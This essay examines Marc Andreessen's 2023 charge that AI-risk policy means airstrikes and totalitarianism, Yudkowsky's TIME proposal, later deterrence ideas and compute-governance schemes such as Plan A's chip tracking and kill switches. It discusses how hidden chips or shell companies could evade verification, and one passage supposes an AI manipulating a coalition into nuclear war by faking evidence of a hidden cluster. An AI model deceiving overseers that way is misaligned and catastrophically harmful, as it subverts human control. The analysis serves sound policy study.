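# Marc Andreessen's charge that AI-risk policy means airstrikes and totalitarianism, and the replies

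## What Andreessen argued in 2023, and why

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, an American software engineer turned venture capitalist, published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he accused people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) of wanting remedies worse than the danger. He wrote that some of them want military airstrikes on data centres, and that stopping the spread of AI would take a totalitarian government with control over every computer. Defenders of AI regulation answer that the airstrikes were proposed as a way for states to enforce an international agreement, and that rules could cover specialised chips without restricting ordinary computers.

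As a student, Andreessen co-created Mosaic, which Shin (2023) described as the first widely used web browser. He later co-founded the browser company Netscape and then the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). When the essay appeared, Fortune (2023) pointed out that AI was core to many of the start-ups he backed, and described his outlook as libertarian. The podcaster Sam Harris, who interviewed him that month, listed Meta among his board seats (Harris (2023), in *Debating the Future of AI*), and Meta had begun sharing language models with researchers that February. None of this makes his argument wrong, but his own incentives are relevant because he put so much weight on other people's.

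### The spring of 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop voluntarily.

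Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this far too weak. He had been writing for roughly two decades about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. On 29 March he argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt, and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

By May, people inside the industry were raising the alarm as well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing, which would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Andreessen published his essay a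 week later, on 6 June. Fortune (2023), citing Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, reported that he wrote it because of a "hysterical freakout" in Washington.

Most proposals for controlling AI target hardware. Developers produce a large model in a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips or GPUs. Nvidia's H100 was the leading one in 2023. Engineers measure the computing power used, or "compute", in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4's training run used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. One chip would therefore need about 1,600 years to do that training run, and ten thousand chips would need just under two months.

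Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training one. A few chips can run a large model, and a laptop can run a small one. If the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, making it open-weight, anyone with the hardware can run it and nobody can recall the copies. Much of the dispute over Andreessen's essay is about whether he was describing these easily copied models or the large, expensive data centers used to train them.

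### The airstrike charge

Andreessen (2023) sorted the fears about AI under numbered headings. In order, they were that it will kill us all, ruin society, take jobs, worsen inequality and help bad people do bad things. His charges about airstrikes and totalitarianism appear at opposite ends of that list and are different kinds of claim.

Andreessen brought up the airstrikes when he addressed whether AI will kill us all, an idea he called "a profound category error". He argued that billions of years of evolution primed animals to fight to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

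He then turns to the people who do believe it. On a16z's page, he describes their demands as ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He names neither Yudkowsky nor TIME, though the op-ed is plainly the best-known source for the airstrikes. He objects to the reasoning that because nobody can rule out a future catastrophe, society must take precautions that may involve a great deal of violence and death. He asks what would falsify the prediction of doom, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. In his view, the believers' only answer is that he can't prove it won't happen.

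Andreessen's case contains a serious argument that doesn't depend on his comparison of AI to a toaster. Suppose a policy lowers the probability of catastrophe by some amount *r*, the catastrophe would do harm *L*, and the policy does harm *C*. A simple weighing favours the policy when *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is human extinction, and someone treats that harm as infinite, then any *r* above zero justifies any finite *C*, including the harm from bombing. Nobody can measure *r*, so no observation could give a believer reason to stop. Andreessen didn't write the argument out this way, but it is the best reading of his complaint that people combine untestable hypotheses with calls for force.

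The weak spot in Andreessen's argument is that if no experiment can establish the danger, none has established safety either. "It's not alive" is a poor substitute for such an experiment, since a chess program isn't alive and can still choose winning moves. A defender of precaution can also cap *L* at a finite value and include the risk of war in *C*, which makes the calculation an ordinary argument about probabilities.

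Andreessen also questioned the motives of people calling for AI regulation. He borrowed the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers", which the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. In the Prohibition era, Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from the ban by selling it illegally. In AI, he argued, the Baptists are those who truly believe it could cause a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals, leaving a government-backed cartel. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as his example. Congress presented it as an answer to banks that were "too big to fail", but he wrote that the same banks then grew much larger.

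That is a decent reason to be suspicious of Altman's licensing proposal, but a weaker one for dismissing the people who wanted OpenAI shut down along with its competitors, since a cartel gains little if its members aren't allowed to build the product. Andreessen dealt with them by counting anyone paid to worry about AI as a probable bootlegger. By that standard, an investor in AI start-ups who argues against AI rules would also be suspect. He did concede that questioning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

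Andreessen's harshest label was "cult". He took Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism (the belief that a total transformation of society is coming) and inserted AI bans, airstrikes and "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" in square brackets. Most of his argument depends on those insertions. The same definition would also fit a fair part of his own essay, in which he writes that AI that replaced all human labour would send the economy on a "straight spiral up to a material utopia".

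### The totalitarianism charge

The charge of totalitarianism comes from his discussion of the last numbered risk, the only one he accepted. AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, he wrote, "no question". Some people conclude that society should ban AI before that happens. He replied that AI is harder to control than plutonium because it is "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code". Free courses and papers teach it, he argued, open-source versions multiply by the day, and it will soon be everywhere. He wrote that stopping it would take "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers", or armed men in black helicopters seizing GPUs, and that "we would not have a society left to protect".

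Andreessen is arguing here that a ban would require a world government, whether or not its supporters want one. To answer him, they have to show that something milder would work, not just that they never proposed a world government.

The strongest form of the argument is that a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe fails if one determined group evades it, so the enforcers have to reach everyone who could build the dangerous system. How much policing that takes depends on how much hardware it takes to build the system. Inspectors have only a few sites to check if it needs a building with ten thousand chips, but they have to watch everybody if it needs just one good computer and a downloaded file. Andreessen assumed the second case, which was close to right for running open-weight models but wrong in 2023 for training frontier models, as the 1,600 chip-years show. The United States had already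 restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, eight months before he compared AI to air.

His criticism was also directed at an outright ban. Licensing and compute thresholds (levels of compute above which a rule applies) are much less restrictive, so he needs a further premise to extend the criticism to them. He supplied it earlier in the essay, in a part on harmful speech, where he wrote that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He cited social media as evidence, arguing that once platforms had a system for removing the worst content, agencies and activists pressed for ever wider removal. He offered no evidence about whether chip rules would expand in the same way.

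As an alternative, Andreessen proposed that police enforce existing laws, which already prohibit hacking the Pentagon and building a bioweapon, and that legislators ban new misuses as people find them. He also wanted governments and companies to use AI for defence, for instance in cybersecurity, or in cryptographic signatures that let people prove a video is real. However, punishing a crime afterwards works when society survives the crime, and a bioweapon attack is the standard example of one it might not survive. He saw this problem, which is why he relied so heavily on defensive AI, but he gave no reason to expect defence to keep pace with attack in every field.

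Andreessen also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for authoritarian population control and intends to export it, and he called Chinese dominance in AI the single greatest risk. He therefore argued that big companies, start-ups and open-source developers in the West should build as fast as they can. In his view, caution is dangerous partly because, if the West holds back and China doesn't, the world gets the surveillance state anyway.

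### What he added in interviews

Later in June he defended the essay on two long podcasts. His interview with the computer scientist Lex Fridman ran more than three hours, and Fridman's outline lists separate chapters on the dangers of AI, nuclear energy and China. The airstrikes come up in the opening minutes, according to TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, a machine-made summary that is more reliable for its gist than its wording. Andreessen argued there that scientists have a terrible record as moral judges of their own inventions, and that the policies people want against AI risk would do extraordinary damage. Later he returned to open-source AI, which he thought nobody could control without an authoritarian surveillance state.

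In the same summary, Andreessen asks where an evil AI would get its GPUs. It's a good question, but it damages his case that "AI is like air." If chips are scarce enough to hold back a superhuman AI trying to get them, they are scarce enough for a government to count, so the same system can't be both "like air" and held back by a lack of chips at the same time. He can still say that the scarcity is temporary, or that it limits large models but not small ones.

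Harris was the less friendly host. He has argued for years, most visibly in a 2016 TED talk, that a machine could be dangerous without malice if it were highly competent and its goals differed even slightly from ours. He compares this to builders destroying anthills without hating ants. His argument contradicts the claim that only evolved creatures can threaten us. Harris listed both evolution and the alignment problem (how to make an AI's goals match what people intend) among the episode's topics.

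If Harris is right about that, it matters a great deal how much warning people would get, which is a question of fact. In his essay, Andreessen objects to using violence as a precaution based on an untested theory. Yudkowsky would answer that people get no second chance with a superintelligence, so a policy that waits for proof comes too late.

### The premises

Andreessen mixed his claims about facts with his claims about costs, and they need different kinds of evidence. The airstrike argument comes out like this:

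1. AI has no goals of its own and will not decide to kill people. (Fact)
2. Nobody can test the contrary prediction. (Fact)
3. People who believe it are calling for airstrikes and for acts that risk nuclear war. (Fact)
4. Violence on that scale is too high a price for protection against an untestable danger. (Cost)

Andreessen concluded that their beliefs should not shape the law. Whether premise 3 is true depends on the text of the op-ed. Even if it is true, it counts only against the people who hold that view, and most signatories of the pause letter and the extinction statement had not asked for anything like that.

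The totalitarianism argument has a different shape:

1. The knowledge and software for building AI are already everywhere. (Fact)
2. Stopping AI would therefore require control of all computers, worldwide. (Fact)
3. Such control would destroy the society it was meant to protect. (Cost)
4. Existing law and defensive AI can deal with misuse. (Fact)
5. Restraint in the West would hand the lead to China, with grave results for freedom. (Fact and cost)

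He concluded from these premises that nobody should try to stop AI and that the West should develop it faster. Hardly anyone disputes premise 3. Premise 2 is the most open to objection, because it follows from premise 1 only if software is all that a dangerous AI needs.

### What he has said since

After the November 2024 election, Andreessen said that events had proved him right. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he described meetings with Biden administration officials in spring 2024. By his account, they told him not to bother funding AI start-ups because the government meant to deal with two or three large companies under its close control. When he objected that AI is mathematics and is taught everywhere, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again.

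If that is accurate, it is his best evidence for the cartel he predicted. But it is one man's recollection of private conversations, and the administration's published policy was much milder. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs but did not set up a licensing system, and in July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. In the same interview, Andreessen restated the essay's worry about speech in stronger terms, calling AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media.

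His view of the technology has hardly changed. In August 2025 he was still describing AI as code, and he compared the fear of it to earlier fears of nuclear power (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*). In 2026 he expected the long-term effects to be overwhelmingly good, despite growing public fear of automation and surveillance (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*). He also talked there about AI agents, which are programs that pursue an assigned task through many steps. Such agents make his 2023 statement that AI "doesn't have goals" harder to defend without adding "of its own".

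Andreessen's role has changed more than his opinions. He warned against government control of AI, and in 2026 he formally advises the government on it as a presidential science adviser. That June he discussed export controls and competition with China at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argued there that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026).

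## Did the TIME op-ed call for airstrikes?

Yes, in his March 2023 TIME op-ed, Yudkowsky told governments to be ready to bomb data centres. The notes he posted over the next two days explain that sentence without retracting it. The dispute is over whose data centres he meant, who would carry out the strikes, and whether anything he wrote supports the "nuclear war" in Andreessen's description.

### The proposal in order

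Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He thought making such a system safe could easily take thirty years, and that nobody would get to learn from a failed first attempt. He hadn't signed the letter calling for a six-month pause because so short a pause would do very little on that timetable.

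He asked instead for a worldwide halt to new large training runs, with no end date and no exemption for governments or militaries. (He considered exempting AIs trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop the idea if it complicated matters at all.) Governments would also shut down existing large GPU clusters and cap the compute anyone could use to train an AI. The cap would fall over the years, because programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, for example, a cap fixed at the compute used to train GPT-4 would, after three years, allow a model that would have needed eight times that much in 2023.

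Yudkowsky called for "immediate multinational agreements" to keep large AI training runs from moving abroad, and for tracking every GPU sold. He then wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

In his next paragraph, on diplomacy, he wrote that governments should say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. He added that they should stop treating AI as a contest between nations and that anyone talking of arms races "is a fool".

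### Andreessen's description and the text

Andreessen wrote of "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He was right about the airstrikes and right to call them military, since Yudkowsky was addressing states with air forces. Nothing in the op-ed invites a private person to attack anything. Yudkowsky worried that readers would miss this, and in a note of 30 March he complained that people who called his proposal "violence" might end up encouraging actual terrorism.

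The phrase "nuclear war" is about half right. Yudkowsky didn't propose using nuclear weapons. After people began to claim that he had, he clarified on 31 March that a coalition should destroy the data centre even if the country building it has nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate with them. He added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. This was more than two months before Andreessen's essay, so Andreessen had little excuse for including "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" in his definition of a cult.

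However, Yudkowsky's clarification makes the op-ed sound a little milder than it was. When he quoted his own sentence about nuclear risk, he used an ellipsis in place of the words that rank preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Readers did not misread him if they concluded that he would accept a nuclear war if it were necessary to stop a superintelligence.

Accepting some risk of nuclear war also has a precedent. NATO has done it for more than seventy years by promising to defend its members against a nuclear-armed Russia. Unlike NATO, which would be responding to an armed attack, Yudkowsky's coalition would be responding to the existence of a data center.

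The data centre in Yudkowsky's example is in a country that has not signed the treaty, so it is also imprecise to say, as his defenders often do, that he was only describing how to enforce one. Under the law of treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. An alliance that bombed the data centre would therefore be imposing its rule on a country that had broken no promise. Yudkowsky conceded most of this on 31 March. He agreed that most international agreements bind only their signatories and called his own plan "extraordinary", but he thought a plan that needed every country's signature would be impossible.

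Andreessen's description is least fair to people other than Yudkowsky who worry about AI. The pause letter, which had 1,125 signatures when Business Insider reported on it, called for governments to step in if the labs refused to pause. That would ultimately mean enforcement by police and courts, not airstrikes. The extinction statement proposed no policy. In June 2023, the airstrike proposal was Yudkowsky's alone. By 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, had drafted a treaty along similar lines.

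### Lawful force

Yudkowsky's main reply to his critics was that all politics rests on force and that he had merely been honest about it. When legislators pass a law, people who defy it go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. A treaty that works may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit such consequences. He wrote that anyone who thinks the treaty doesn't justify the force it would require is free to argue that, and that he had described that force plainly to help them do so.

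This reply is a good answer to people who were shocked that the op-ed mentioned force, but it doesn't address Andreessen's complaint, which was that the force isn't worth using. It also makes treaties sound more violent than they are. Governments mostly keep their agreements because they want the other side to keep them too, or because they fear losing trade, and very few treaties are backed by the threat of bombing.

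He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, using the example of a city councillor who enforces zoning rules that he thinks are wrong. The rules ultimately depend on armed police, but someone who shot the councillor would be misusing language if he said that the councillor had been "violent" first. That distinction is reasonable within a country, but it is much less clear what makes an airstrike on another country lawful. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where Russia, the holdout in Yudkowsky's own example, has a veto. His coalition would have to stretch self-defence to cover attacking a data centre that hadn't yet caused any harm, or admit that it was acting outside the law because it thought the stakes were high enough. Admitting this would fit the rest of his argument better.

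His precedent was Osirak, the unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in June 1981. Without that raid, he argued, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The raid shows that a state can destroy a dangerous facility from the air without starting a general war. But it is close to useless as a legal precedent, because the Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. Iraq had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not, whereas in Yudkowsky's plan the countries inside an agreement would strike one outside it.

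Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret programme. Iraq was already fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Syria had none either when Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, so the two strikes provide little evidence about what would happen if someone bombed Russia or China.

### Would the threat work?

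Yudkowsky wanted all this announced beforehand because he blamed both world wars partly on governments that failed to make clear what they would fight over. He argued that if the United States, Britain and China believed a large Russian cluster might kill everyone, they would attack it whatever Russia threatened. It would be much safer for Russia to know that before it started building. He pointed out that this holds even if the coalition is wrong about AI, because avoiding an accidental war depends on Russia knowing what the coalition believes and will act on.

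Some of the sharpest objections came from people who share Yudkowsky's fear of AI. One of them imagined China's leader becoming convinced of the danger and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI, or China would bomb data centres in Silicon Valley. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and expect a second ultimatum if it gave in to the first. It might well speed up its AI research and move the computers somewhere that bombs couldn't reach. China would then have to either back down, having achieved nothing, or attack a nuclear power.

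The reversal is effective, but it leaves out part of Yudkowsky's plan. His coalition would already have closed its own clusters, so it would be asking the holdout to follow the same rule, and the holdout would face most of the world's major powers instead of a single rival. That makes the demand easier to accept, but a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would still see foreigners threatening to bomb it over a computer project.

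The same critic made another point that I'd expect defenders of the op-ed to find harder.

If most governments feared AI enough to risk nuclear war over it, they would have many gentler options, such as spending vast sums on safety research, imposing sanctions, or cutting the holdout off from new chips. AI would probably also be less dangerous in that world, so an airstrike would prevent less harm.

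The critic imagined Uganda building a large computing cluster to look for a cure for a local disease, and foreigners destroying it under a treaty Uganda had never signed. False alarms are also a worry, since the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. An AI that wanted a nuclear war would only have to persuade the coalition that a hidden cluster existed.

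### Remedy and diagnosis

None of this bears on whether Yudkowsky is right about AI. The chance that an AI ends up with the wrong goals depends on how training works, not on what policy he proposed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly complained in his 2023 reply, *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, that Andreessen attacks the motives of people who fear AI without answering their argument about misalignment.

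An extreme remedy is still a reason to demand better evidence before acting, and Andreessen reasonably asked what would falsify the prediction. The remedy may also make people trust the author's judgement less, but that is weak evidence against the prediction, since many researchers share some of his fear and reject his plan. The critic who attacked the brinkmanship granted that it might make sense for someone who thought doom nearly certain.

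An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an airstrike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 4 billion people, about half of humanity. The expected toll is 400 million deaths. Suppose the strike also halves the chance that the data centre leads to extinction, which would kill all 8 billion.

| Chance of extinction without a strike | Chance after a strike | Expected deaths averted | Expected deaths from war |
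|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 3.6 billion | 400 million |
| 10% | 5% | 400 million | 400 million |
| 1% | 0.5% | 40 million | 400 million |

Someone who starts at 90 per cent thinks the strike saves nine times as many people as it kills, while someone who starts at 1 per cent thinks it kills ten times as many as it saves. They can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree completely about the horror of nuclear war.

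The assumption that a strike would halve the danger is also generous. If the country has a second site under a mountain and the strike removes only a tenth of the risk, the break-even point rises from 10 per cent to 50. Counting all the people who would never be born can make it arbitrarily low again, which leads to the problem of infinite harm behind Andreessen's complaint. A threat that works does less harm than any of these figures suggest, because no strike takes place.

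### Strikes as security policy

Andreessen treated airstrikes on data centres as a cult's fantasy, but within two years people with much better connections in Washington were discussing them. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes their forecast that great powers will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival and will stop it by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure.

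Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argued that it already described the position of the AI superpowers. Their plan needs no treaty because they expected each state to sabotage its rivals out of self-interest, whereas Yudkowsky wanted states to agree on a ban and then defend it. Doing without a treaty avoids the awkward question of what a non-signatory owes to anyone, but it also means there is no shared rule that might have made a strike look like something other than an act of war.

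By that December, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, described a policy debate that ranged from military pre-emption to a "Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. Data centres have since become targets in a conventional conflict as well, with Iran bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

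The loudest argument came in September 2026, over a report by Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that Stokes wanted the United States to prepare for action against China's AI development, up to and including strikes on its data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, went further, describing the report as a proposal to carry out strikes and saying that critics had widely called it reckless.

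The think tank's own summary is milder. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, Stokes makes nine recommendations, none of which is to bomb China. The closest is a rehearsal in which officials would work out when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China on AI.

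The headlines did have some basis. Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that doing so would cross a threshold in relations between the two countries. A Chinese-language article, 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), relays the South China Morning Post's account, which lists preventive strikes before China has AGI among the report's options. According to the same account, Stokes told an online event on 3 September that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such action. These accounts suggest that he wants officials to plan for strikes and study their consequences. That falls well short of recommending a strike, though most governments would say much less in public.

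华侨网 quotes one critic by name, William Hartung, who analyses arms issues for the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit in Washington. Hartung said attacking data centres because of what China might or might not do with them later would be extremely reckless and could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Critics had raised the same objection to Yudkowsky in 2023.

Yudkowsky's plan at least required the countries doing the bombing to close their own clusters first. In Stokes's scenario, the United States is pursuing AGI itself and worries that China will get there sooner. Andreessen shared that worry in 2023 and proposed building faster.

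## How limits on AI chips would be enforced

Under a treaty of the kind Yudkowsky wanted, governments would bomb a data centre only after everything else had failed. Officials would mostly enforce the limits much as they enforce customs and factory rules, by registering the plants that make AI chips, checking who buys the chips, and visiting the buildings where they run.

Andreessen thought trying to control AI was hopeless because he treated it as mathematics and code, which anyone can copy. Supporters of compute governance, which regulates AI through its chips and data centres, mostly agree with him about code. They start with hardware because chips can't be downloaded. The first argument for this approach in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is that frontier AI requires computing power and will probably need more of it. Governments could control where chips go, have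 manufacturers build monitoring features into them, or both.

The number of chips an owner has also limits how much computing the owner can do. Ten thousand H100s, for example, can complete only about half of GPT-4's training run in a month. An inspector who knows how many chips a building holds can work out the largest training run that could have happened there since the last visit, without relying on the owner's claims.

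Enforcement would work much better for data centres than for drones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) outlines workable ways to check compliance with some AI agreements, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices, especially weapons.

### One chip under Plan A

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* is the group's year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". The group called it a recommendation, not a prediction, in its launch post. Neither government trusts the other in the scenario, so each has to be able to catch the other cheating.

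Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, described the AI chip supply chain in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies can design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel, and China's SMIC. Under the plan, the factories would register with the government, ship only to licensed customers, and admit auditors from both countries. The auditors would need a count of the chips and a record of where each one went.

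It would be harder to check that a chip is what its designer says it is. This check matters because a factory that can tamper with a chip can also tamper with its monitoring features. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of the available techniques, found that no single one gives enough protection. It recommended combining several, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips.

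The buyer, Google for example, also registers, submits to inspections, and needs permission to resell. The seller does a "know your customer" check, like the one a bank does before it opens an account. It finds out who really owns the company and refuses the sale if the law bars them. Criminals have used shell companies to get around the banks' checks for decades, so somebody also has to check that the chip stayed where the buyer said it would.

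IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares three ways of checking where an exported chip is. Inspectors can visit, which works well but costs a lot. They can ask for a live video tour, which is cheaper but easier to fake now that AI can generate the footage. Or a trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server in Singapore can't get a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, in under about 26 milliseconds. A reply in four milliseconds means the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may just be busy.

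The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring the third method, location checks on advanced chips. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) noted that the plan did not say how the checks would work or what they would cost. Chips that report their location to the American government are hard to sell in China, and Nvidia was already having to deny that its chips contained "backdoors", The Spokesman-Review reported that August.

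Then the chip goes into a data centre that must be registered, open to inspectors and very secure against cyberattack. Older chips have to go to such data centres too. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Plan A team expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly by finding the buildings that house them, which use as much power as a small city, and otherwise through sales records. Each government would then move its chips to licensed "whitesites" that the other can audit.

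If a country owned a million H100s and hid 1.5 per cent of them, it could use those 15,000 chips to repeat GPT-4's training run in about 39 days. The team replies that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on nobody finding a much more efficient way to train AI, which is very hard to predict. One commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* judged that sudden design advances that need far less computing power than frontier systems are rare.

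Finally, the operator reports the size of the training run to a public database and has to prove that the chips are running the code it declared. One way is for the operator to save its work at regular intervals, so that an inspector can pick stretches at random, rerun the declared code on trusted machines and compare the results. If the operator cheated in 1 per cent of the stretches and the inspector checks 300 chosen at random, the chance of missing the cheating entirely is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

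Companies won't want inspectors to see their models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much compute and what data a run used without revealing the model's parameters. Much of this doesn't exist yet. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the monitoring equipment Plan A needs was one to two years away. He had recently recommended grants to groups building it, so he isn't neutral.

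### What an ordinary person would notice

Almost nobody would notice the factory and sales rules, except perhaps through higher prices. Alexander guessed that AI chips might cost a few per cent more, while the price of a given amount of computing power already falls by about 30 per cent a year.

The data centre rules are more worrying, because people's conversations with AI run through data centres. Plan A would fit these with optical taps, devices that copy the signals in the cables. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that governments could then see nearly everything people do with AI, in a world where most business and politics runs on it.

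The plan includes "zero data retention", which means the company keeps no record of what users type. But according to the critique, only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide would get that protection in full. Another 100 million would get a weaker, probabilistic version, and the cap for computing with no such protection is 100 billion, a million times the fully protected amount.

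Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives his team had considered, with the possible exception of a nearly complete pause in AI development. He added that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. That concession is helpful because it means the agreement could work without most of the exposure. But privacy would then depend on governments choosing to keep it in the agreement, and the critic expects them to drop it.

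### Switching off the chips

Under Plan A, if inspectors catch a country cheating, the other side could shut down that country's chips before considering bombing. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need the same from America. Either country could therefore shut down the other's chips by withholding the messages.

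The cryptography is already in common use. Keep the Future Human points out that most modern phones refuse to install an unapproved operating system and can become useless to a thief. But a government trying to get around the limits would have resources that a phone thief lacks, such as an intelligence agency and a laboratory for taking chips apart. Alexander concedes that the full system may not be ready in time, in which case governments would start with cruder kill switches.

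Forethought argues that Plan A could make a successful breakout much faster if the switches fail, even though the plan makes cheating easier to see. Plan A lets countries keep accumulating chips and lets researchers publish algorithms that nobody is allowed to use. A country that broke out of the deal would have both, and might reach superintelligence within a week.

It is also unclear who would decide that someone had cheated. The LessWrong critic points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas the evidence of a dangerous training run might be the opinions of experts who disagree with each other. In one part of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a new technique and Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they reach a deal. Kokotajlo answered that even this would be an improvement on the present, and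 invited better ideas. He may be right, but a government would want to know the rules before giving a rival the power to shut down its economy.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

Several readers called Plan A's chip rules a global panopticon. Alexander replied later that July in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, comparing the rules to American regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make those drugs and the pharmacies that buy them register and submit to inspections. Pharmacies also record each sale in a database that doctors in the state can consult.

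As a psychiatrist, he finds these rules maddening because they lead to paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and people who don't make, sell or take the drug hardly know the rules exist. He argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

He estimated that chip regulation would go from about the 50th percentile of annoyance among American industries to about the 95th. A footnote lists the estimates behind this: his own was from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert's from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's from the 60th to the 97th. Their averages are roughly the 40th and the 89th, so his figure for the final burden is, if anything, slightly unfavorable to his own side. However, none of the estimates is based on measurement, and they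 rank the regulatory burden on an industry, not how much freedom everyone else would lose.

The Xanax comparison is a good answer to the claim that registering factories leads to tyranny, but it's less reassuring about enforcement in general. The Controlled Substances Act, which governs Xanax, also covers cocaine, and Alexander himself blames the cocaine ban for no-knock raids and drug cartels. The difference is mostly that a few licensed companies make nearly all the Xanax, while cocaine comes from many hidden producers who can't be licensed. AI chips are like Xanax in this respect, as long as making them takes a factory like TSMC's.

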